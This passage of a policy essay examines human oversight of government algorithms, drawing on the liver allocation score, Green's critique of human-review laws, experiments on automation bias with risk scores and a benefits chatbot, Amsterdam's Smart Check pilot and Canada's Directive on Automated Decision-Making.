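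Even a good panel would not have solved the scheme's largest problems. A surgeon considering one offer could not have known that cancer patients across the country were missing out, which took national statistics and a simulation to discover. In September 2019, an untested software change, introduced alongside updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes, altered how many patients appeared on the lists for named offers and took eight days to remove. Surgeons could not have used an override for patients missing from those lists. As with Australia's aged care rules, correcting the formula also helps everyone at once.

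For these reasons, oversight of the formula matters more than oversight of each match. The people overseeing the formula also have to be willing to overrule the statistics. In May 2023, after discussions among the scheme's advisers, the agency stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, although this factor was statistically significant in the models.

But oversight of the formula has been too slow to protect people already on the list. The agency reviewed the scheme ten years after the warning about age, and the 2022 update had kept the five-year limit. According to PSC Support, the draft review found that the agency had left some agreed changes undone for more than five years. Patients who are dying this year need a way to appeal in the meantime.

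### What patients could find out, and the 2025 review

Patients have to know what the score is before they can appeal. Narayanan and colleagues recount the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who learned by accident that an algorithm would determine her place on the list. Her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service to explain, it repeatedly told her she would not understand. She eventually found an online calculator, built by a surgeon at Edinburgh and his team, and used it to see how much her age counted against her.

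She could not have learned this from a list of inputs. The official allocation policy names all 22 inputs and describes the score as a difference in expected survival, but it doesn't mention the five-year limit, which causes much of the harm to younger patients. One extra sentence and a worked example would have shown most readers the problem.

The draft review, which the agency presented to patients in September 2025, recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. It also proposed a simpler score based on need, with extra points for certain diagnoses and possibly a measure of quality of life. PSC Support strongly backed these ideas. Until the new system had proved fair, however, it wanted doctors to keep choosing who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

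Quality of life is hard to measure, and the review acknowledged that no validated tool exists for this purpose. But a score that counts only deaths from liver disease would count years of waiting as a success, however much the patient suffered. One patient, who had a transplant at 27, told the charities of having planned suicide after a couple of years on the list.

The committee had finished its work by December 2025, according to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*. Ian Rowe, one of the researchers who exposed the error about cancer, is leading the changes with Lisa Mumford.

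A score based on need would drop the prediction of survival after a transplant, which now has little effect on how patients are ranked. This change alone would not help younger patients much, because if the new score still used age to predict who would die soonest on the list, it would put many of the same older patients first. The recommendation that the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted factor is the most likely to change younger patients' ranking.

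## What experiments show about human reviewers

Laws that require a person to review automated decisions are usually based on the assumption that the person will catch mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares that assumption with research on how people use algorithms. Green collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for particular systems, and sorted them by what the reviewer is expected to do.

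Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human to reconsider a decision. Fourteen documents stress that staff remain free to disagree with the software. The other seven require human input to be "meaningful", which generally means that reviewers can override the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

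### The case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that people cannot do what these rules ask. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve every result without reading it. Giving staff real discretion does not guarantee better decisions either. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Several of the "meaningful" policies encourage explanations of how a system reached its result, but these can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

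He also sees a contradiction when agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can still improve the results if she can tell which ones to override. Suppose the software is right about 90 of 100 claims, each of which the agency either grants or refuses. If a caseworker overrides ten results at random, she will correct about one error and create about nine, so accuracy will fall to 82 percent. If she knows things that the software doesn't, and six of her ten overrides are right, accuracy will rise to 92 percent.

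Green also argues that requiring review makes bad systems look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Australia's health department similarly attributed wrong aged care classifications to what assessors had entered.

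This criticism would partly hold even if reviewers were good at catching errors, because senior officials, not reviewers, choose the system. Green would therefore require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly, with evidence that the planned review works, before they use it.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Ten of Green's 41 documents concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Some come from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses software to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county says the software does not dictate the outcome because supervisors have full discretion. A technical fault let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova check how staff used that discretion (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

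When someone calls the county's hotline, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, software gave the worker a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. The score reflected the risk that the county would later remove a child from the home or receive another report. If the removal score for any child was 18 or more, the software marked the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

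The fault caused some database searches to wrongly return zero, so a family's past contact with the authorities could be missing from the calculation. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals, the county's term for the cases that calls create.

Staff investigated 66 percent of the cases that the software marked as mandatory. They investigated 57 percent of the families it had marked by mistake, so they corrected fewer than half of those errors.

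The reviewers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Their extra caution seems to have been justified, because social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

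The call workers could make up for a wrong score without realising it was wrong. Suppose the software missed three earlier investigations of a family and showed a score of 12. A worker who opened the family's file would see those investigations and might send someone for that reason alone. The caller could also tell her that a child had missed a week of school, information the software had no way to get.

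The workers seem to have used the software's score to choose which families to visit, without treating it as final. Before the county introduced the software, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have counted as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71 percent of such cases, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at around 45 percent.

Staff may have corrected low scores more readily than high ones because missing an abused child is worse than making an unnecessary visit. But an unnecessary visit can frighten a family, and it uses time an investigator could have spent on another child.

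The study compared the displayed scores with those the same model would have produced with the right data. If the model itself overestimated the risk for certain families, the corrected scores would be wrong too, and this comparison would not reveal it. The study therefore shows that staff can make up for missing data, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can spot a flaw in the model. The faulty scores were also usually close to the corrected ones, so staff rarely faced an absurd result.

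### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer can also make an algorithm's results less fair. In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

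In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. It did not matter much whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, which suggests that the problem lay in participants' existing beliefs about the minority.

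Selective adherence can create a gap between groups even when the software treats them equally and the reviewers reduce the total number of errors. Suppose software wrongly flags ten majority teachers and ten minority teachers as poor performers. If reviewers reject six of the flags on majority teachers but only three on minority teachers, they correct nine errors but leave four majority teachers and seven minority teachers wrongly flagged.

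A third experiment, on Dutch civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement may not last once memories of the scandal fade.

### Fair and discriminatory AI in hiring and lending

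Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory AI if they knew it discriminated (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that showed how much of a loan they would repay.

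The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" kind left both out and was less accurate, at about 85 percent compared with about 91 percent for the generic kind.

In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with an AI whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done, which gave participants some reason to choose carefully.

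The warning made no difference to how closely people followed the advice. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

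This weak influence still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, participants tended to prefer women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce discrimination by nationality.

EU Policy Lab (2025), a summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported. But participants often rejected the discriminatory AI's advice, so its bias probably affected fewer choices than if it had decided alone. They rejected the fair AI's advice just as often, though, so oversight weakened the influence of both systems when it should have weakened only that of the discriminatory one.

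Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences. Their data support this only in part, because participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The fair AI neither strengthened nor removed participants' own biases.

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants, who put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. These participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

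### A benefits chatbot with planted errors

Generative AI gives reviewers a different problem, because its fluent advice can sound equally convincing whether it is right or wrong. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how such advice affected 125 nonprofit caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles claim food assistance. Government officials, not the caseworkers, decide the claims.

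Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. The questions were hard because they came from areas where officials often make mistakes. The researchers asked everyone not to look anything up. A control group of 31 caseworkers had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers planted wrong suggestions so that the chatbot's overall accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 percent.

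On average, caseworkers did better even with a poor chatbot. The control group got 49 percent right, caseworkers with the worst chatbots (53 to 73 percent accurate) got 57 percent, and those with the best (at least 96 percent accurate) got 76 percent.

The averages don't show how much damage a wrong suggestion did. The researchers looked separately at 35 questions for which they had shown at least some caseworkers a wrong suggestion.

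| Type of question | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | With a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 30% | 85% |
| Medium | 54% | 22% | 79% |
| Hard | 22% | 13% | 68% |

On easy questions, most caseworkers would have been right if the chatbot had not misled them. A right suggestion on these questions raises their accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 45, so the chatbot has to be right more than about 80 percent of the time to do more good than harm. On hard questions, a right suggestion raises accuracy by about 45 points and a wrong one lowers it by 9, so a chatbot that is right only one time in five would still help overall.

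The figures for easy questions come from only four questions, so the exact threshold is uncertain. But the difference is large enough to matter to an agency. A chatbot could raise the average score of the agency's staff while causing mistakes in routine cases that they used to handle correctly.

Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. Caseworkers reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

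Participants also rejected a lot of good advice. When every suggestion was right, they still answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly. Telling staff to be more sceptical would therefore address only their acceptance of bad advice, and might make them reject even more correct suggestions.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), an earlier experiment with generative AI, found a similar pattern. People answered 55 percent of questions correctly by themselves and 71 percent after consulting a language model, while the model alone got 75 percent. Participants moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong, so they could detect some errors, but not enough to beat the model.

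Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Wilson and colleagues, reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two also tended to help when the AI alone was no better than the people.

By this demanding standard, a caseworker whose score rises from 49 to 76 percent with help from a nearly perfect chatbot counts as a failure, because the chatbot alone would have scored higher. An agency that wants its caseworkers to give better advice would be pleased with that result, but the comparison is much more troubling if the agency wants them to protect people from the chatbot's mistakes.

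### Why reviewers catch some errors and miss others

Studies disagree partly because they involve different kinds of judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where the right answer can be known now, such as what is wrong with a machine. Researchers have mostly found the opposite problem, a reluctance to follow even a reliable algorithm, in predictions about people's future behaviour. The two larger experiments fit this pattern fairly well. Caseworkers followed most suggestions about benefit rules, while hiring and lending professionals largely ignored predictions about applicants.

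Access to independent information probably explains much of the good result in Allegheny County. Call workers could hear the caller and open the original records, which still held the correct data. The caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study had only the question, the suggestion and their memory. The appeal tribunal for South Africa's relief grant had similarly limited information.

However, being able to look things up does not always help. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined people who searched for information with a chatbot. Their accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot had given them the right answer, and opening more non-AI web pages had almost no effect on it. This may be partly because people search more when a question is difficult, which would hide some of the benefit. But a general search is also less useful than a case file, because the searcher has to find the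 relevant page and decide whether to believe it.

Reviewers can spot some errors in a single case, but others show up only across many cases. A call worker can see that a family with a long history of investigations has a low score. But a recruiter who sees an AI rank a man above a woman can't tell from that pair whether the AI is discriminating, because the man may be the better candidate. Participants in the European experiment knew about the pattern of discrimination in advance, but nobody had told them what to do about it in a particular case.

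The evidence on reviewers' experience is mixed. Allegheny's call workers had learned to judge cases before the software arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. In the chatbot experiment, caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, but those with more did only slightly better. In a report on the same project, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues found that the chatbot improved accuracy particularly for newer staff. The report came from the company that built the chatbot.

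These findings are compatible, because new staff have the most to gain from the software's correct answers but also know the least about how to spot its mistakes. If an agency hires people who have always worked with the software, its average accuracy could rise for years while its ability to detect faults declines. None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether that happens.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking complex tasks and time pressure to greater reliance on automated advice. In the chatbot experiment, caseworkers took about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so they do not seem to have spent extra time checking the suggestions. About 37 percent of them failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept these people in their main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too.

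Conditions outside experiments can be worse. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people involved in British public services about the use of AI, especially in support for children with special educational needs. The interviewees described poorly prepared staff and gaps in accountability. Some said council workers were secretly putting confidential case notes into ChatGPT. A manager who doesn't know that AI wrote part of an assessment has no reason to check it for the kinds of mistakes AI makes.

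Higher stakes may make people more careful. An Allegheny call worker who dismissed a serious report could leave a child in danger, while a participant in the European experiment risked losing a few euros. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite also finds less automation bias among people who have to answer to others for their decisions. But real work also brings heavier caseloads, boredom and pressure from managers, so reviewers could do better or worse on the job than in the laboratory.

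Staff may also stop using a tool that performed well in a trial. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of the chatbot in Los Angeles, during which use tended to decline. The randomised experiment could not have shown this, because the suggestions appeared without staff having to ask for them.

### Outbreaks, emergencies and rare errors

These studies do not test decisions about whom to quarantine, when to issue a flood warning or which patient should get an intensive-care bed, and those decisions differ from the ones tested in ways that could change the results. A forecaster may have two minutes to check a warning, with no file to consult and no second opinion. A health official who wrongly cancels a quarantine order may cause infections that she never hears about, so she cannot learn from the mistake as easily as a call worker who later sees an investigator's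 findings.

That kind of time pressure would probably increase automation bias. But an experienced forecaster who can see the radar also has independent information, which seems to have helped reviewers in Allegheny County. An agency would have to run drills with planted errors to find out which effect is stronger in its own control room.

The studies also concentrate on people in the loop and offer little evidence about supervisors on the loop or senior officials over it. Green's survey has the same focus, since he defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result.

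Errors were far more common in the experiments than they would be in a good system. Caseworkers with the worst chatbot saw 21 wrong suggestions among 45 questions. If a benefits system is wrong once in a thousand cases, a caseworker who reviews 90 files a day will meet an error about once every 11 working days. She could approve everything for two weeks without doing any harm, and she would get no sign that she had stopped paying attention. A 45-question experiment cannot show whether she would still notice the next error.

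## Designing review that catches errors

An agency can check whether its reviewers have a realistic chance of noticing errors before it tests whether they do. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a reviewer is effective only if she has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the case and the system, controls her own attention and actions, and intends to do the job properly.

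In their account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An agency therefore can't fairly blame a reviewer for an error it gave her no way to see or correct.

### Conditions an agency can check

An auditor could look for evidence of each condition.

| Condition | Evidence to ask for | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | A log of overrides that took effect | The reviewer can record an objection, but the result stands |
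| Knowledge of the case and the system | The original documents and a list of the system's known faults | The reviewer sees only the data that caused the error |
| Self-control | Cases per day, shift lengths and time spent on each case | The reviewer is too tired or bored to concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The targets managers use to judge reviewers | The agency rewards fast approvals |

Gaube and colleagues divide noticing an error into three steps. The information has to be available, and the reviewer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. In the case of the man whose housing claim failed because one employer paid him late, the agency needs to collect better evidence if it never asked for his payslips. If the payslip is on page 14 of an attachment, the agency needs a better screen. If the caseworker sees the payslip but doesn't realise that it explains the mismatch, she needs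 training.

Once a reviewer has seen a high risk score, she tends to notice the facts that support it. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing her the system's result only after she has formed her own view. This takes longer, so an agency might do it only for proposed refusals. Training works better if it includes mistakes the system has made, though Green cites research showing that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

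Reviewers also need a manageable workload. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops explored how people experienced the work, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

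Incentives can undermine careful review. A target for cases closed per day rewards reviewers for quickly accepting the system's output. Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who must file a report for every override may stop overriding. An agency could reduce this problem by asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals too, so that agreeing with the system isn't always less work. Adding a second reviewer can backfire if each relies on the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified when they applied their framework to hiring.

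### When review makes the results worse

Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a system gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those errors but also overturns 5 percent of the 920 correct results. She corrects 40 errors and introduces 46, so the agency ends up with 86 errors instead of 80.

The general formula is:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + w × (1 − e)

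Here e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and w is the share of correct results she overturns. With these values of c and w, review reduces total errors only if the system is wrong more than about 9 percent of the time. Her review would lower a 20 percent error rate to 14 percent but raise a 1 percent error rate to about 5.5 percent.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose the 1,000 cases are all proposed refusals of housing support. Her 40 corrections help people who qualify, while her 46 mistakes give money to people who don't. Leaving aside the cost of the review, it is still worthwhile if a wrong refusal does at least 15 percent more harm than a wrong payment. That seems likely when people who are refused support could lose their homes.

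A second person could also check the first reviewer's 86 overrides, of which 40 were correct and 46 mistaken. If she keeps 36 of the correct overrides and cancels 23 of the mistaken ones, 67 errors remain, or 6.7 percent. She has to look at only those 86 cases.

### How many reviewers an agency needs

Reviewing 1,000 cases a week at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours. That requires about nine full-time reviewers who work 37.5 hours a week and do nothing else. If meetings, training and leave reduce reviewing time to 30 hours each, the agency needs about 11. An agency with three full-time reviewers has less than seven minutes for each case, even if its procedures require a thorough examination.

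An agency that can't afford nine reviewers could have a person review only the cases that most need it. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of including the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system uses it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, people choose more accurately from such a set than from all possible answers.

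If the system passed 200 of the 1,000 cases to human reviewers, two reviewers could handle them. But the reviewers would never see some of the errors. Robodebt's averaging rule, for instance, gave one definite figure for each person, however wrong that figure was. The agency would therefore also need to review a random sample of the cases the system decided alone.

### Planting known errors

An agency can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers catch. It could alter copies of old files so that the system's result is wrong, mix them with real cases, and make sure that no planted decision reaches a claimant.

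Suppose it plants 60 errors and the reviewers catch 30. The estimated detection rate is 50 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points

The true rate could therefore plausibly be from 37 to 63 percent. That range is too wide to show whether the review in the first calculation reduces errors. At 37 percent, the agency would get about 9.6 percent of cases wrong, and at 63 percent, about 7.6 percent, compared with 8 percent without review. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many planted errors, or 240.

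The agency also needs to include files with results it knows are correct, to see how many the reviewers overturn. If they overturn 10 out of 200, the agency can estimate that they overturn 5 percent of correct results, give or take 3 points.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers caught half of the planted errors and 40 real ones over the same period, there were probably about 80 real errors in total, and they missed about 40. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

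The agency should spread the planted errors out, because reviewers who meet an error every few minutes will be unusually alert. If reviewers handle 1,000 cases a week and one case in 100 contains a planted error, planting 60 errors would take six weeks. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors they missed would also give them some of the feedback that professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment said they lacked.

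### The objection about general-purpose AI

These calculations assume that a result is clearly right or wrong. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that this is often untrue of general-purpose AI, such as language models that write summaries and assessments.

When facial recognition software matches a suspect to a photograph, a police officer can add information the software lacks, such as that the suspect was in hospital at the time, without repeating the comparison. But when a language model summarises the evidence in a case, it does the officer's analysis for her. To find a mistake, she has to already know the correct analysis or repeat the work herself.

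A model can write a convincing justification that has little to do with how it produced its answer, so asking it to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. Confining these models to low-stakes work is also difficult, because a routine incident summary becomes high-stakes when a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. The paper therefore recommends that police pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for particular policing tasks.

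An agency that can't check every AI summary could check a sample. If a model summarises 1,000 files a week and checking each summary against the full file takes 45 minutes, checking them all would take 20 full-time staff, while one person could check 50. To see whether the summaries are good enough, the agency could have one official decide a case from the summary and another decide it from the full file, then count how often they disagree. It would need to compare that with how often two officials disagree when both read the full file. Sampling can show whether the system is reliable enough to use, but one reviewer would still leave 950 summaries unchecked each week, so sampling is not enough by itself for high-stakes decisions.

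The agency could also require the model to link each statement to a page in the file. A caseworker could then quickly spot an invented diagnosis or a wrong date. But she could confirm every statement in a summary of medical evidence and still not know that it left out a specialist's letter on page 31.

The most promising reply is to give the model a narrower task. The agency could ask it to list every payment in the file, with its date and amount, instead of assessing the claim. The paper objects that the model is still general-purpose, however narrow its task appears. The model could indeed still invent a payment. But a list of payments has a right answer, so the agency can measure the error rate on a few hundred files that staff have checked by hand, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

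None of these replies works well for a written assessment of whether a child is safe at home. An agency that insists on proper review of such assessments should expect to save little time.

### Approval before use

Green doubts that better design can fully fix human review. Even if reviewers caught every error, that wouldn't help with a system the government shouldn't use at all, such as one that tracks people accurately but unjustly. His alternative, "institutional oversight", first requires a written justification and then public approval.

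The agency would first write a report. If using the algorithm crosses a "red line" by violating basic rights, the agency would have to abandon that use. Otherwise, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
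| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must test them together. Green suggests starting with members of the public, who are easier to recruit, and then testing the staff who would do the job. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor overrides after launch, including whether staff treat racial groups differently.

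The public or an elected body would then review the report. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses a published report at an open meeting and then votes. For state and federal agencies, he suggests that the agency publish its proposal, invite comments and explain how it has responded to them.

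This process suits a welfare system that will run for years, but it would be too slow for the first weeks of an outbreak. A legislature could approve an emergency system for a few weeks and require the full report before renewing it. Public approval is also a limited safeguard, since voters may support a system that mostly harms an unpopular minority.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of the testing that Green recommends when it developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. An investigation can be distressing, because officials may demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias.

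Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model scored each application using 15 pieces of information, none of which directly stated the applicant's gender or ethnic background. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The city also planned several stages of human review, according to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. One employee would check whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide the claim. The city wrote instructions to discourage staff from trusting the model's results too much, and trained them to use those results.

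Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table converts Lighthouse Reports' percentages for the original model into numbers per 1,000 applicants.

| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
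| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with no problem whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how many applications need investigating, equalising one measure generally makes another less equal. The city chose to equalise the number of wrongly flagged people per 1,000 applicants because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

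The city reweighted the training data so that past cases in which non-Western applicants had a real problem counted for less, and those in which they had none counted for more. It did the opposite for Western applicants. The two groups then had almost the same share of wrongly flagged people, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for bias against parents.

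*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting can cause harm that fairness measures and overall accuracy do not reveal. It recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

The city consulted people outside the project but didn't always follow their advice. The Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, opposed the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate, warned that a model that seemed fair to migrants overall could still discriminate against migrant women. According to an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot, and did not get to vote on it. A vote could have forced the city to answer the Participation Council's objections.

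The mid-2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had but was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The model probably produced the extra flags because more than half of its training cases were marked as needing investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. The city could have corrected for this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Even if the model treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large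 about 15 percent of the time.

Some of the team wanted another 12 months to test and improve the model. That would have produced more reliable figures but exposed more people to needless investigations, unless the city went back to checks that had no consequences for applicants. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with such a biased algorithm. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

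The employee who checked each flag could stop an unnecessary investigation, but the city found the bias against women only by comparing groups. The city could also have checked whether this review protected applicants by counting how often employees rejected wrong flags.

A right to appeal may not be enough to gain the trust of the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in developing AI systems of this kind.

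The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot. One is that the model can judge better than staff which applications to investigate. The pilot's results contradicted this, but the entry does not mention that.

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. The city's earlier analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by 2025. A review like the one Green proposes should therefore measure the existing process the same way as the algorithm, so that whoever votes on the proposal can compare the two.

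## Canada: four impact levels with duties that rise at each

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, and Canada's federal government already requires something similar. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must fill in a questionnaire about each new system and publish the results before launch. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and the department's duties grow stricter as the level rises. Unlike Green's proposal, the directive does not require approval from the public or a legislature.

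The directive took effect in April 2019, and the government last amended it on June 24, 2025, after a fourth review. Departments had until June 24, 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI rules.

### Which systems are covered

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to software that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. It defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that "affects legal rights, privileges or interests". The examples in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include assessing a benefit application, deciding whether someone may enter the country and opening an investigation into a person's conduct.

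Canada's directive applies when an officer makes the final decision but software provides a score, a recommendation or even a summary of the client's file. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having someone approve every result, the loophole Green found in bans on "solely" automated decisions. The directive covers fixed rules as well as AI, and pilots as well as finished systems, as long as they affect real clients.

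The guide leaves out software that only performs calculations or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. In practice, it can be hard to tell which software this excludes. Robodebt's averaging should be in scope because it replaced an official's judgement about what a person had earned each fortnight, though a department might have called it a calculation because it was simple arithmetic. Applying South Africa's income limit can also require judgement, such as deciding whether a gift from a brother counts as income, even though the limit looks like a clear criterion.

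### How the questionnaire produces a score

The questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The maximum scores below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, effects on people with disabilities |
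| System | 9 | 17 | What the software can do and who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its results, whether it changes with use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision involved |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how reversible they are |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information, security classification |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
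| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted and when |
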